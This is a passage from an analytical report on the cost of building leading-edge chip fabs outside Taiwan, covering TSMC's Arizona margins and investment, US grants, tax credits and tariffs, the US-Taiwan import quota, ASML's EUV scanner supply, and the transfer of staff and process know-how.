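Evidence for Japan and Europe is thinner still. Intel has no matching fab in Taiwan to compare with its 3 nm-class fab in Ireland, and TSMC's first 3 nm fab in Japan is not due to start volume production until 2028. Subsidies give a rough idea of what it takes to attract a fab. Germany agreed to pay €5 billion towards a TSMC plant in Dresden costing over €10 billion. Japan promised up to about ¥1.2 trillion, roughly $8 billion, for two fabs in Kumamoto that TSMC estimated at the time would cost more than $20 billion. But governments bid against each other for fabs, so a subsidy of 40% or 50% of a fab's cost can exceed the real difference in cost between countries. The Dresden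 plant and the first Kumamoto fab are also for older kinds of chips rather than leading-edge ones.

### The effect on TSMC's profits

TSMC reports how much its new overseas fabs lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. In October 2025, TSMC (2025) cut its estimate of the reduction for that year from 2–3 percentage points to 1–2, crediting its larger overall scale. In 张's transcript of the October 2026 call, the estimate for 2026 is close to 2 points, rising to 3–4 points over the next several years as more American fabs ramp up.

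These are small numbers for a company whose gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. In July, TSMC expected the ramp of N2 to lower its margin by another 3 to 4 points in the second half of the year, so one new process was reducing its margin more than all the new overseas fabs together. TSMC's reported quarters and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast add up to about $176 billion of revenue in 2026, so a two-point loss from overseas fabs is still $3.5 billion, and a loss of 3 to 4 points would be $5.3 billion to $7 billion.

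A small drop in the company-wide margin can also result from a much lower margin at the new fabs. If they brought in 10% of revenue, for example, their own margin would have to be 48% to pull the company-wide margin down from 68% to 66%. They would spend $52 on production for every $100 of sales, against $32 elsewhere, or over 60% more. Fabs that are half-empty in their first years, or that make older, less profitable chips, could easily produce a gap of that size. TSMC's figures therefore don't contradict either Chang or TechInsights.

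The margin also leaves out what customers and taxpayers pay. Wei said on the October call that wafer prices depend on where the wafers are made, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, a Taiwanese news report. Customers who want American wafers therefore pay part of the extra cost, taxpayers pay another part through subsidies, and TSMC's shareholders bear the rest.

### From $165 billion to $265 billion, and the disputed $365 billion

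TSMC has repeatedly raised its planned investment in Arizona, from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. Wei said the latest $100 billion would probably pay for at least four more plants, counting both fabs and packaging plants.

TSMC says its official investment in Arizona "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). Remarks at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on December 4, 2026 had seemed to announce a third increase of $100 billion. Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters the same day that Wei had meant the increase announced in July, but a White House official stood by $365 billion. TSMC's figure is the one to use, because TSMC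 would have to spend the money and has not described any plants that a further $100 billion would build.

The $265 billion is announced spending with no fixed timetable. It is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026, which is $60 billion to $64 billion. The company can afford this if demand holds up. It had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and its operations bring in more cash than it spends on new plants.

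The plan is a costly way to create jobs. Wei expects 18,000 new jobs at TSMC itself, or nearly $15 million of investment per job, although there would also be 40,000 construction jobs and 20,000 jobs at other firms.

### Grants, tax credits, shares and guarantees

**Grants.** The CHIPS and Science Act funds grants to firms that build fabs in the United States, paid out as each project reaches agreed milestones. In 2024, TSMC was awarded $6.6 billion, plus up to $5 billion in loans. The grant was about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC planned to invest at the time, but is only 2.5% of the $265 billion it plans to invest now. President Trump called the law "a horrible, horrible thing" and urged Congress to abolish it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. His administration has rolled back the law's funding for research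 and worker training.

**Tax credits.** The same law lets a firm subtract part of the cost of a new fab and its machines from its federal tax bill, or receive that amount in cash if it owes too little tax. Congress set the rate at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025 for plants that enter service from 2026. On the cheaper American fab in the example above, a 35% credit on the full $25 billion would be worth $8.75 billion, more than the $5 billion gap in capital cost with Taiwan. The credit is a much bigger subsidy than the grants, but it gets less attention because officials don't negotiate the amount with each firm. The 2022 law gave firms until the end of 2026 to start construction, so they had a strong reason to break ground by then, even on a fab whose output nobody needed soon.

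**State shareholdings.** In August 2025, the US government took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion. It used existing funding, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Unlike a grant, the stake lets taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise. In exchange, the government gave up profit-sharing and repayment rights attached to earlier grants, and the deal did not commit Intel to building any extra fabs. Japan's government has also bought shares in a chipmaker, Rapidus, but there the money pays for a new producer.

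**Loan guarantees.** A guarantor promises to repay a lender if the borrower cannot, so the borrower can get a loan more easily and at a lower rate. The promise costs public money only when borrowers default. In January 2026, Taiwan agreed to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for its companies' investments in the United States. If companies borrowed $250 billion under the guarantees and 2% went unpaid, the cost would be $5 billion. TSMC has large reserves and hardly needs this help. The guarantees matter more to the smaller firms that supply a fab with chemicals, parts and maintenance, which might not otherwise find a bank willing to finance an American plant.

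### Tariffs in force and tariffs threatened

Tariffs, like subsidies, encourage companies to build fabs domestically, but they raise money for the government. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax or limit imports that threaten national security. President Trump used it for chips on January 14, when he signed the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which adopted a two-phase plan.

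The first phase put a 25% duty on a narrow class of advanced chips and some products containing them. Goods for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, the public sector, and most consumer and industrial uses are exempt. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the duty targets AI accelerators by their performance and memory bandwidth, and that the data-centre exemption is the expensive one. About $143 billion of computer processing units entered the US almost entirely free of the duty in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25% duty on those goods would have come to about $36 billion.

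The second phase would put a significant tariff on a much wider range of chips, with an offset programme that lowers duties for companies investing in American chip production. The proclamation gives no rate for the wider tariff and no formula for the offset. It ordered the Commerce Department to report on the market for data-centre chips by July 1, so that the president could decide whether to change the first tariff. Stan found that the department had still not published the report in late August.

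In September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that officials were drafting the new tariffs and said firms building in the United States would get relief, as Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026) reports. The ideas under discussion included duties on laptops and servers that contain chips, and separate rates and quotas for each country. On December 4, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. That was still a threat, and neither the broader tariff nor the offset programme had taken effect.

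*Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate trade case that proposes duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods and cites the country's large share of the memory market. The official notice exempts semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026) in the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, so the Section 232 plan matters more for Korean chipmakers.

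The Council on Foreign Relations says the threat of tariffs is largely why TSMC raised its U.S. investment to $165 billion. When Wei announced the next $100 billion, he instead pointed to demand from American customers and support from federal, state and city governments. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, so demand probably explains most of its total expansion. Tariffs more plausibly influence how much of that expansion goes to Arizona.

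Pressure to invest can also conflict with other American policies. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped a roughly $45 billion plan for two flash memory plants in New York. Lee reports that SK Hynix had hoped to help pay for them with sales from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, but had not obtained American licences to send more machines there. SK Hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM, with mass production due in the second half of 2029.

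The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, estimated that extending the tariff to data centres, which are exempt, would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity. The association opposes the tariff, so its estimate is probably high. But most accelerators will have to come from abroad for several years whatever the tariff, so buyers would pay a tax on chips they could not get at home.

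### The quota for Taiwanese firms

On January 15, 2026, the day after the proclamation, the United States and Taiwan signed terms that tie tariff relief to new capacity. According to the US Department of Commerce's fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States, and the United States will cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The $250 billion in credit guarantees is separate from this investment, but adding the two to get $500 billion of investment would be misleading because guaranteed loans may finance some of the same kinds of projects.

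A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States may import chips equal to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during an approved construction period. It pays a reduced rate on imports above that limit during that period. Once the fab is complete, the multiple falls to 1.5.

Under the rule, a company building a fab for 20,000 wafer starts per month, for example, can import chips equivalent to 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. Afterwards, it can import 30,000 duty-free and make 20,000 in the United States. To keep supplying the American market with 50,000 a month duty-free, it therefore has to replace 20,000 imported wafers with local ones.

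Suppose the second phase brings a 25% duty and a wafer's worth of chips is valued at $20,000. The quota would then save the company $3 billion a year during construction and $1.8 billion a year afterwards. If each American wafer cost $4,000 more than a Taiwanese one, the extra cost of running the new fab at full output would be just under $1 billion a year. At those values, the quota alone would justify building the fab.

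The rule also rewards a company for planning a large fab but gives it little reason to build quickly, because it gets the larger import quota before it has paid the higher cost of making wafers in America. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how strictly officials approve the construction period and whether they count installed machines or actual output as "capacity", a term the fact sheet does not define.

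As long as chips for data centres enter the United States tariff-free anyway, the quota for now mostly protects against a tariff that the country has not imposed. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that Taiwan's legislature had to review the deal and that the detailed rules were still to come. A wider trade agreement reached in February refers to the promise of preferential treatment and must also go to the legislature, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Lutnick wants to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, a goal that Taiwan's vice premier has called unrealistic and that many Taiwanese see as a threat to their security.

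### Does duplication waste money?

Taiwan makes leading-edge chips more cheaply, so economists object that paying for similar fabs elsewhere uses money, machines and engineers to produce chips the world could have had for less. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that the extreme case, making every large region self-sufficient in chips, would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%.

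Supporters answer that a second source is insurance. In the same 2021 study, Boston Consulting Group calculated that if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, electronics makers worldwide would lose about $490 billion in revenue. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. Fabs in Arizona could prevent only a small part of those larger losses, because they also come from disrupted trade with China and turmoil in financial markets.

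Insurance is worth buying, on average, if its yearly cost is lower than the yearly chance of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would prevent. In the earlier example, an American fab cost $5 billion to $17.5 billion more than the same fab in Taiwan. If firms built one a year, the extra cost might be around $10 billion a year. Suppose fabs outside Taiwan could prevent a fifth of the $490 billion loss, or $98 billion. The spending would break even only if the chance of a year-long stoppage were about 10% a year. But TSMC's revenue has roughly tripled since 2021, and if the possible loss has grown as much, the break-even chance is a little over 3%. If the fabs instead prevented one-twentieth of Bloomberg's blockade loss, or about $250 billion, the break-even chance would be 4%.

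Some analysts would put the risk of a blockade or war above those levels and others well below, so the calculation doesn't settle the argument. The policy's value also depends on how much output the overseas fabs could replace. If they could replace only half as much as assumed, the break-even chance would double. Accelerator dies made in Phoenix would be of little use in a blockade if they still needed packaging in Taiwan, so a packaging plant in Arizona may add more insurance per dollar than another fab.

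The argument also explains why governments are involved. TSMC would get only part of the benefit from keeping phone makers, carmakers and data centres supplied during a crisis, so on its own it would probably build less capacity abroad than its customers' countries want.

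## Are there enough machines to equip fabs in several countries at once?

In October 2026, ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, said it would not be able to supply all the machines its customers want in 2027 and 2028. Even if a subsidy pays for the machines, a country that wants a new leading-edge fab in those years therefore has to compete for scanners with other countries and with existing fabs.

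### Why EUV scanners are scarce

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The mirrors have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, and Zeiss is the only company that makes them.

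Assembly also takes many months. ASML puts the light source, optics and wafer-handling parts together in a cleanroom, tests the machine, takes it apart for shipping and rebuilds it in the customer's fab. Every scanner needs its own set of Zeiss optics. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the company would stop making an older model once it ran out of optics for it, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

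ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV scanners at about 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. It had the same plans for immersion scanners, the deep-ultraviolet machines that print many of the other layers. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) converts the percentages into machines:

| Year | Standard EUV scanners | Immersion scanners | Status in July 2026 |
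|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 130 | Expected |
| 2027 | 85 | 170 | Planned |
| 2028 | 110 | 220 | Under study |

These targets had already risen. In April, ASML was aiming for at least 60 EUV scanners in 2026 and said it could make at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Newer scanners also work faster. Dassen expects the machines ASML ships in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026, which means the average machine would be about 12% more productive.

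In July this looked like enough. Dassen described 85 machines as a balance between what customers wanted and what the supply chain could deliver. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported relief among investors. Customers then raised their forecasts again. By October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet expected planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase. JPMorgan analysts who met Dassen say this means more than 110 EUV scanners in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

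Fouquet said in July that ASML could build 110 scanners a year in its existing cleanrooms, so the limit is how fast ASML and its suppliers can make parts and finished machines. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026), but the new site is unlikely to add many scanners before the end of 2028.

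ASML and its suppliers also have reason to be careful about expanding, because chipmakers tend to invest in waves. In Morningstar's pessimistic scenario, ASML's sales growth stalls in 2029 and 2030, after the expansion. Down payments from customers now cover some of that risk. ASML will raise its prices from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*. The increase may help pay for expansion but won't produce more scanners in the short run.

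A newer scanner, called High-NA, could eventually ease the shortage. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. A wider cone lets the scanner print finer features, so one High-NA exposure can replace several standard ones. Intel has started using a High-NA scanner for some of its 18A processors. But ASML ships only a few of these machines, and Fouquet said the company was still working to make them as mature as the standard model.

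### How many scanners does a fab need?

A fab needs enough scanners to make every EUV exposure on every wafer it starts. The number is

N = (W × E) ÷ (r × u × h)

where W is wafer starts per month, E is the number of EUV exposures each wafer needs, r is the number of wafers a scanner can expose per hour, u is its effective use and h is the number of hours in a month, about 730. Effective use is the scanner's real output as a share of what it would produce if it ran at its rated speed all month. Maintenance, breakdowns, test wafers and waiting all lower it. So does a layer that needs more light than the rating assumes, because the scanner has to expose each wafer for longer.

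ASML specifies its newest standard model, the NXE:3800F, at 260 wafers per hour, according to MarketBeat. Many machines now in fabs are slower, so 230 is a reasonable figure for a new fab with a mix of models. Chipmakers don't publish the other two inputs. Outside estimates for the 3 nm class are around 20 to 25 EUV exposures per wafer, and 65% is plausible for effective use.

At 230 wafers an hour and 65% effective use, a scanner makes about 109,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 25 exposures, one scanner can process about 4,400 wafers a month. A fab with 50,000 wafer starts per month therefore needs 11.5 scanners, or 12 in practice. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time, then several together.

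| Assumption | Wafers per scanner per month | Scanners for 50,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4,400 | 12 |
| 260 wafers an hour | 4,900 | 11 |
| 330 wafers an hour | 6,300 | 8 |
| 50% effective use | 3,400 | 15 |
| 80% effective use | 5,400 | 10 |
| 20 exposures per wafer | 5,500 | 10 |
| 30 exposures per wafer | 3,600 | 14 |
| 260 an hour, 80% use, 20 exposures | 7,600 | 7 |
| 200 an hour, 50% use, 30 exposures | 2,400 | 21 |

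The answer could thus be anywhere from 7 to 21, but is most likely 10 to 15. ASML expects a more powerful light source to raise scanner speed to 330 wafers an hour by 2031. A fab that opens before then will have to start with slower machines and upgrade them later. An outsider can use the same formula to estimate a fab's capacity from its scanners, with the same uncertainty.

Small fabs use scanners less efficiently because a firm can't install part of one. In the base case, a fab with 10,000 wafer starts per month needs 2.3 scanners and has to buy three. Five such fabs in five countries would need 15 scanners to match the output of one large fab with 12. The breakdown of one scanner would also stop a third of a small fab's EUV capacity, compared with a twelfth of the large fab's.

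### Who else wants the machines?

ASML plans to ship 85 EUV scanners in 2027, enough to equip about seven logic fabs of 50,000 wafer starts per month if none went to memory makers. But memory makers will take many of them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all expanding, and each new generation of memory uses more EUV layers. In a July interview from ASML (2026), Fouquet expected revenue from memory makers to grow by 75% in 2026, compared with about 25% from advanced logic. Memory made up 49% of ASML's machine sales by value in the second quarter, though that figure includes other kinds of lithography machine and is only a rough guide to memory's share of EUV scanners. If memory makers take about half of the 2027 scanners, the rest would equip three or four large logic fabs worldwide.

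TSMC's expansion in Taiwan could use up a large part of that. Doubling N2 from 90,000 to 180,000 wafer starts per month would take about 21 more scanners in the base case, though TSMC could move some of them from older lines. Fouquet said chipmakers are also adding capacity at 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm because AI products need many different chips. That leaves them fewer old scanners to spare for new fabs than if customers were simply moving to the newest process.

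China cannot buy EUV scanners and is trying to build its own, but it competes for other lithography machines. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026. ASML is a European company, but DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reports that it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026.

The largest new request may come from Terafab, a joint venture of Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX that plans to make chips in Texas. Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV scanners by 2030, according to a Chinese report that draws on The Information and Nikkei (张, 2026, *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*). If ASML makes 85 EUV scanners in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years, 100 scanners would be almost a quarter of its output over those four years.

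The request fits Terafab's stated ambitions. Terafab aims for a million wafers a month by 2032, with 300,000 for logic and 700,000 for memory. In the base case, the logic wafers would need about 69 scanners. If each memory wafer needs five EUV exposures, the memory wafers would need about 32 more, for a total of about 101.

The ambitions are much harder to believe. The logic target is more than three times TSMC's estimated N2 capacity at the end of 2026, and Terafab has never run a fab. It has set aside $16.8 billion for its Texas site, while 张's report puts the cost of the scanners at $40 billion. That figure is based on $400 million per machine, which is closer to the price of a High-NA scanner. At around $250 million each, 100 standard scanners would cost about $25 billion, still more than Terafab has set aside for the entire site. Tesla and Terafab are also considering Intel as a backup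 manufacturer in case their own fab is late.

Accounts differ on whether ASML has planned for this demand. Dassen said in July that the capacity plans for 2027 and 2028 took Terafab into account, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says* (2026). According to the December report, ASML's internal forecasts include hardly any of the 100 machines. Both could be true if ASML counted a small first phase and Terafab later asked for far more. In that case, a firm order would make the shortage worse than ASML described in October.

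Scarcity also makes a chipmaker's place in the queue valuable. Musk has said that ASML and other suppliers will speed up shipments to Terafab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Unless ASML builds extra scanners for Terafab, another customer will have to wait longer. A start-up such as Rapidus has to win its own place in the queue, whereas TSMC can order scanners for the whole company and decide later how many to send abroad.

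### What it costs to send a scanner somewhere new

As long as scanners are scarce, sending one to a new country usually means not installing it in an existing cluster. It would probably start making chips sooner in the cluster, because trained crews, a working process and most of the other machines are already there. TSMC's first Arizona fab, by contrast, took about two years to go from its first machines to volume production.

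Suppose the 12 scanners for a fab of 50,000 wafer starts per month would start producing six months after delivery in Taiwan but eighteen months after delivery in a new country. Installing them in the new country would reduce world output by up to a year of the fab's production, or 600,000 wafers. That is more than TSMC would produce in six months at its estimated N2 capacity for the end of 2026. The real loss would be smaller, because a fab in Taiwan would also ramp up gradually and the scanners would arrive over many months.

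Terafab could be an extreme example. Its first EUV scanner is due in mid-2027 and could sit idle for some time while builders finish the facility, according to *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* (Tom's Hardware). Musk's "highly aspirational" target for volume production is the second half of 2028. In an established fab, the same scanner could process about 66,000 wafers in fifteen months. Terafab's engineers would get some benefit from developing their process on it, but that would not produce chips for sale.

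Upgrades to scanners already in use widen the gap. Many are software, so they raise output almost at once and with little downtime, according to Dassen. ASML's sales of service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Upgrades are the fastest way to get more wafers during a shortage, and most of the benefit goes to Taiwan and South Korea because they already have so many of the scanners.

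Putting a scanner in Phoenix causes no such loss if Taiwan lacks the cleanroom space, electricity or staff to run it. That is probably not the usual case today, because TSMC is building so much in Taiwan. A shortage of scanners might help explain the year's wait for machines at TSMC's second Arizona fab, although the company has not given this as the reason.

Over a longer period, scanners are much less of an obstacle. If all six logic fabs TSMC has announced for Arizona had capacity for 50,000 wafer starts per month, they would need about 70 EUV scanners. That is more than ASML's planned output of standard machines for 2026, but only about 17% of what it could make from 2027 to 2030 at the rates above. Firms could equip several new clusters by the early 2030s if they spread out their orders and accepted slower growth in Taiwan and South Korea.

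### Other machines and supplies

Twelve EUV scanners at $250 million each cost $3 billion, a fifth of the $15 billion of machines in the earlier example of a 3 nm fab. The rest includes immersion scanners and hundreds of machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. Chipmakers can often choose between suppliers for these, such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. But Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with resist for EUV scanners and develop the pattern afterwards. Lasertec, also of Japan, dominates the market for machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light.

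Suppliers have to send engineers to install the machines and keep them running. ASML is expanding its installation teams along with its factories, and its CEO, Christophe Fouquet, said the teams were one reason it could raise output in 2026. An established cluster can keep a large stock of spare parts and a resident team of engineers for dozens of scanners. A new site with three scanners needs much of the same support, so it either pays more per machine or waits longer for repairs.

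**Chemicals and gases.** A fab needs very pure acids, solvents, gases and resists, and a few Japanese firms make most of the resist for EUV. This dependence became clear in 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of resist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. A new cluster also has fewer local suppliers to fall back on. In September 2025, a power failure at a supplier's gas plant in Phoenix forced TSMC to stop its fab there for several hours and scrap wafers, according to press reports.

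Each EUV scanner draws more than a megawatt, so 12 of them use more than 12 of the 100 megawatts that a large fab can draw. Utilities in most industrial regions can supply 100 megawatts, but new power lines and substations can take years to build, and fabs now compete with data centres for grid connections. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so moving some production abroad could ease its power problems.

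Fabs can clean and reuse much of their water, which is how TSMC can operate in Phoenix, a desert city. The treatment plants add to the cost and need their own permits, but a firm can start building them years before its scanners arrive.

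## Can the skilled people and the know-how be moved?

TSMC blamed the delay at its first Arizona fab on a shortage of people who could install machines. A fab depends on construction tradespeople, technicians, process engineers and the research staff who develop the next node. Training takes days for some technician jobs and most of a decade for a researcher.

In 2024, TSMC promised that its three planned Arizona fabs would create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or about 2,000 per fab. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, estimate that scientists and engineers make up 39% of the American fabrication workforce and that technicians hold nearly half of foundry jobs. Applying those shares to 2,000 jobs gives the rough staffing figures below.

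| Group | Number | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction trades | About 12,000 at the Phoenix site in 2023, with two fabs going up | Four to five years for an electrician or pipefitter |
| Technicians | About 1,000 per fab | Ten days to two years |
| Process engineers | About 800 per fab | A four-year degree, then one to two years in the industry |
| Research staff | Nearly 7,000 planned at TSMC's centre in Taiwan, which serves all its fabs | Usually a doctorate, then years of work on earlier nodes |

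**Construction trades.** Karsten and Koslosky link delays and cost overruns in Arizona and Ohio to a lack of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. But experienced builders can travel. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) counts five main contractors in Phoenix, three of them from Taiwan. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relays a plan to send more cleanroom specialists. A site that builds one fab after another can keep its crews, while a country that builds a single fab may have to reassemble them if it later builds another.

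**Technicians.** More than 50 American community colleges have announced new or expanded chip courses. The shortest, which Maricopa County's colleges created with Intel and TSMC, takes 40 hours over ten days. Over 900 people completed it, but many of those surveyed were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. Colleges can evidently train beginners faster than fabs need them, at least when fabs open late.

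**Engineers and researchers** are harder to find locally. In 2024, six in ten graduates with advanced degrees in relevant subjects from American universities were international students. Participants at a 2025 roundtable held by Karsten and Koslosky's centre worried more about immigration rules that keep such graduates out than about technicians.

### Copying a process to a new site

Small errors add up over a long process. If a process has 1,000 steps and each one leaves 99.99% of the dies unharmed, about 90% survive to the end. At 99.9% per step, only 37% survive.

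Each machine has many settings, such as gas flow, pressure, temperature and time. A firm can send these settings abroad in a file, but the file doesn't include everything the firm's engineers know. An etching chamber behaves differently just after cleaning, parts wear out at different rates, and a fault may not show up until an electrical test weeks later. An engineer who has seen the same pattern of dead dies may know which machine to check. Engineers have written down little of this knowledge, partly because they don't always know which of their habits matter.

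Intel's solution, called Copy Exactly, is to change as little as possible. Engineers at the new fab install the same models of machine, with the same recipes and even the same pipework. They then compare the two sites in stages: first the gases, water and power that enter each machine, then the films and patterns the machines produce, then the electrical behaviour of the transistors, and finally the yield. If something differs, they look for the cause instead of adjusting another setting to compensate. TSMC's shared system of recipes and controls follows a similar principle.

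A firm cannot so easily copy a fab's surroundings, such as its gas supply. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside supplier, Linde, in Phoenix. Patel and colleagues link the 2025 failure at Linde's plant to a fall in the Phoenix fab's quarterly profit from $140 million to $1.4 million, although the scrapped wafers may explain only part of the fall.

Distance also slows repairs. Any two TSMC fabs in Taiwan are less than three hours apart by car, and TSMC executive Cliff Hou says the company can get anything it needs there within an hour. Phoenix is across the Pacific and 15 hours behind Taiwan.

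TSMC had already had trouble at WaferTech, the older plant in Washington State that Morris Chang used for his cost comparison. TSMC set it up in 1996, and operations took four years to settle down. Profit margins on identical products stayed 20% to 25% below those in Taiwan. Chang recalled "a series of ugly surprises", including problems with people and culture.

### Staff, disputes and yield in Arizona

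From 2021, TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to its fabs in Tainan, typically for 12 to 18 months. It also brought engineers from Taiwan to Phoenix, and by 2024 they made up about half of its 2,200 staff there, according to press reports. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them are now near the end of three-year postings. TSMC may extend some postings. If most of these engineers leave and yields hold, that will be the best evidence yet that the transfer succeeded.

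1,000 people is only about 1.4% of TSMC's staff in Taiwan, where 87% of its more than 83,000 employees work. But a new fab needs experienced engineers, and TSMC's new fabs in Taiwan need them too. Later fabs in Phoenix can take experienced staff from the first, while a fab in a new country has to bring them in from abroad. Patel and colleagues suggest that the limited number of Taiwanese engineers would have been an obstacle to a rumoured fab in the United Arab Emirates.

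The first big dispute was over the use of Taiwanese workers. In 2023, TSMC sought visas for several hundred specialists to install machines, and a pipefitters' union in Arizona asked Congress to block the visas, arguing that local people could do the work. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC reached an agreement with the construction unions late that year. In 2026, TSMC still listed visa delays among its main difficulties in Arizona, alongside labour shortages, water and regulation.

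The factory staff had different complaints. American engineers told reporters about very long days, rigid management and meetings in Mandarin, while some Taiwanese colleagues thought the Americans were unwilling to do what the job required. In 2024, current and former employees sued TSMC in California, alleging that it favoured Taiwanese and Chinese-speaking staff. TSMC contests the claims. These disputes may make it harder to recruit and keep local engineers, but the fab still reached volume production.

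Yield is the best measure of whether the know-how was transferred. In October 2024, Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC Arizona, said that early yield there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons why this comparison overstates the Phoenix fab's performance. TSMC had already been improving the process in Taiwan for more than two years, and most of the early chips from Phoenix were small, around 100 mm². Nvidia's processors, made in Tainan, were close to 800 mm².

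Die size alone could explain the difference. At the illustrative defect density used earlier, about 90% of 100 mm² dies work, against about 86% of 145 mm² dies, so two equally clean fabs would show a four-point gap if one made the smaller die and the other made the larger. But if both fabs were making the same 100 mm² die, Phoenix would have had over 40% fewer defects, which would be remarkable for a new site.

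Later statements were more modest. In January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said Arizona's key metrics were approaching those of advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, according to Wang and Kuo's *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*. The fab also made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of volume production, according to Lokmat Times' *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges*. That would be hard to achieve with a bad yield, although the profit also depends on how TSMC sets prices between its own companies. The evidence supports near-parity on a mature 4 nm process, but the 3 nm fab will be a harder test.

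### Kumamoto and Rapidus

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, reached volume production about 32 months after construction began, roughly a year faster than the first Arizona fab. TSMC has called its yield very good but has not given a figure. Builders worked around the clock, and Sony, which part-owns the fab and already ran a chip plant nearby, lent experienced staff.

Some commentators credit a Japanese work culture closer to Taiwan's. That may have helped, but Kumamoto makes 28 nm and 16 nm-class chips without EUV scanners, using processes that TSMC has run for about a decade or more. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much was due to culture and how much to easier work. TSMC's losses in Japan widened in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026), but weak demand for older chips could cause that even in a well-run fab.

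Rapidus, the Japanese start-up, has a much harder task because it has no fab of its own to copy. It sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn IBM's 2 nm process, and in July 2025 it showed working prototype transistors made in Hokkaido. IBM can teach Rapidus how to build the transistor, but it gave up its commercial fabs in 2015 and has never made 2 nm chips in volume, so Rapidus's engineers will have to learn volume production on their own line.

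### How large is the shortage?

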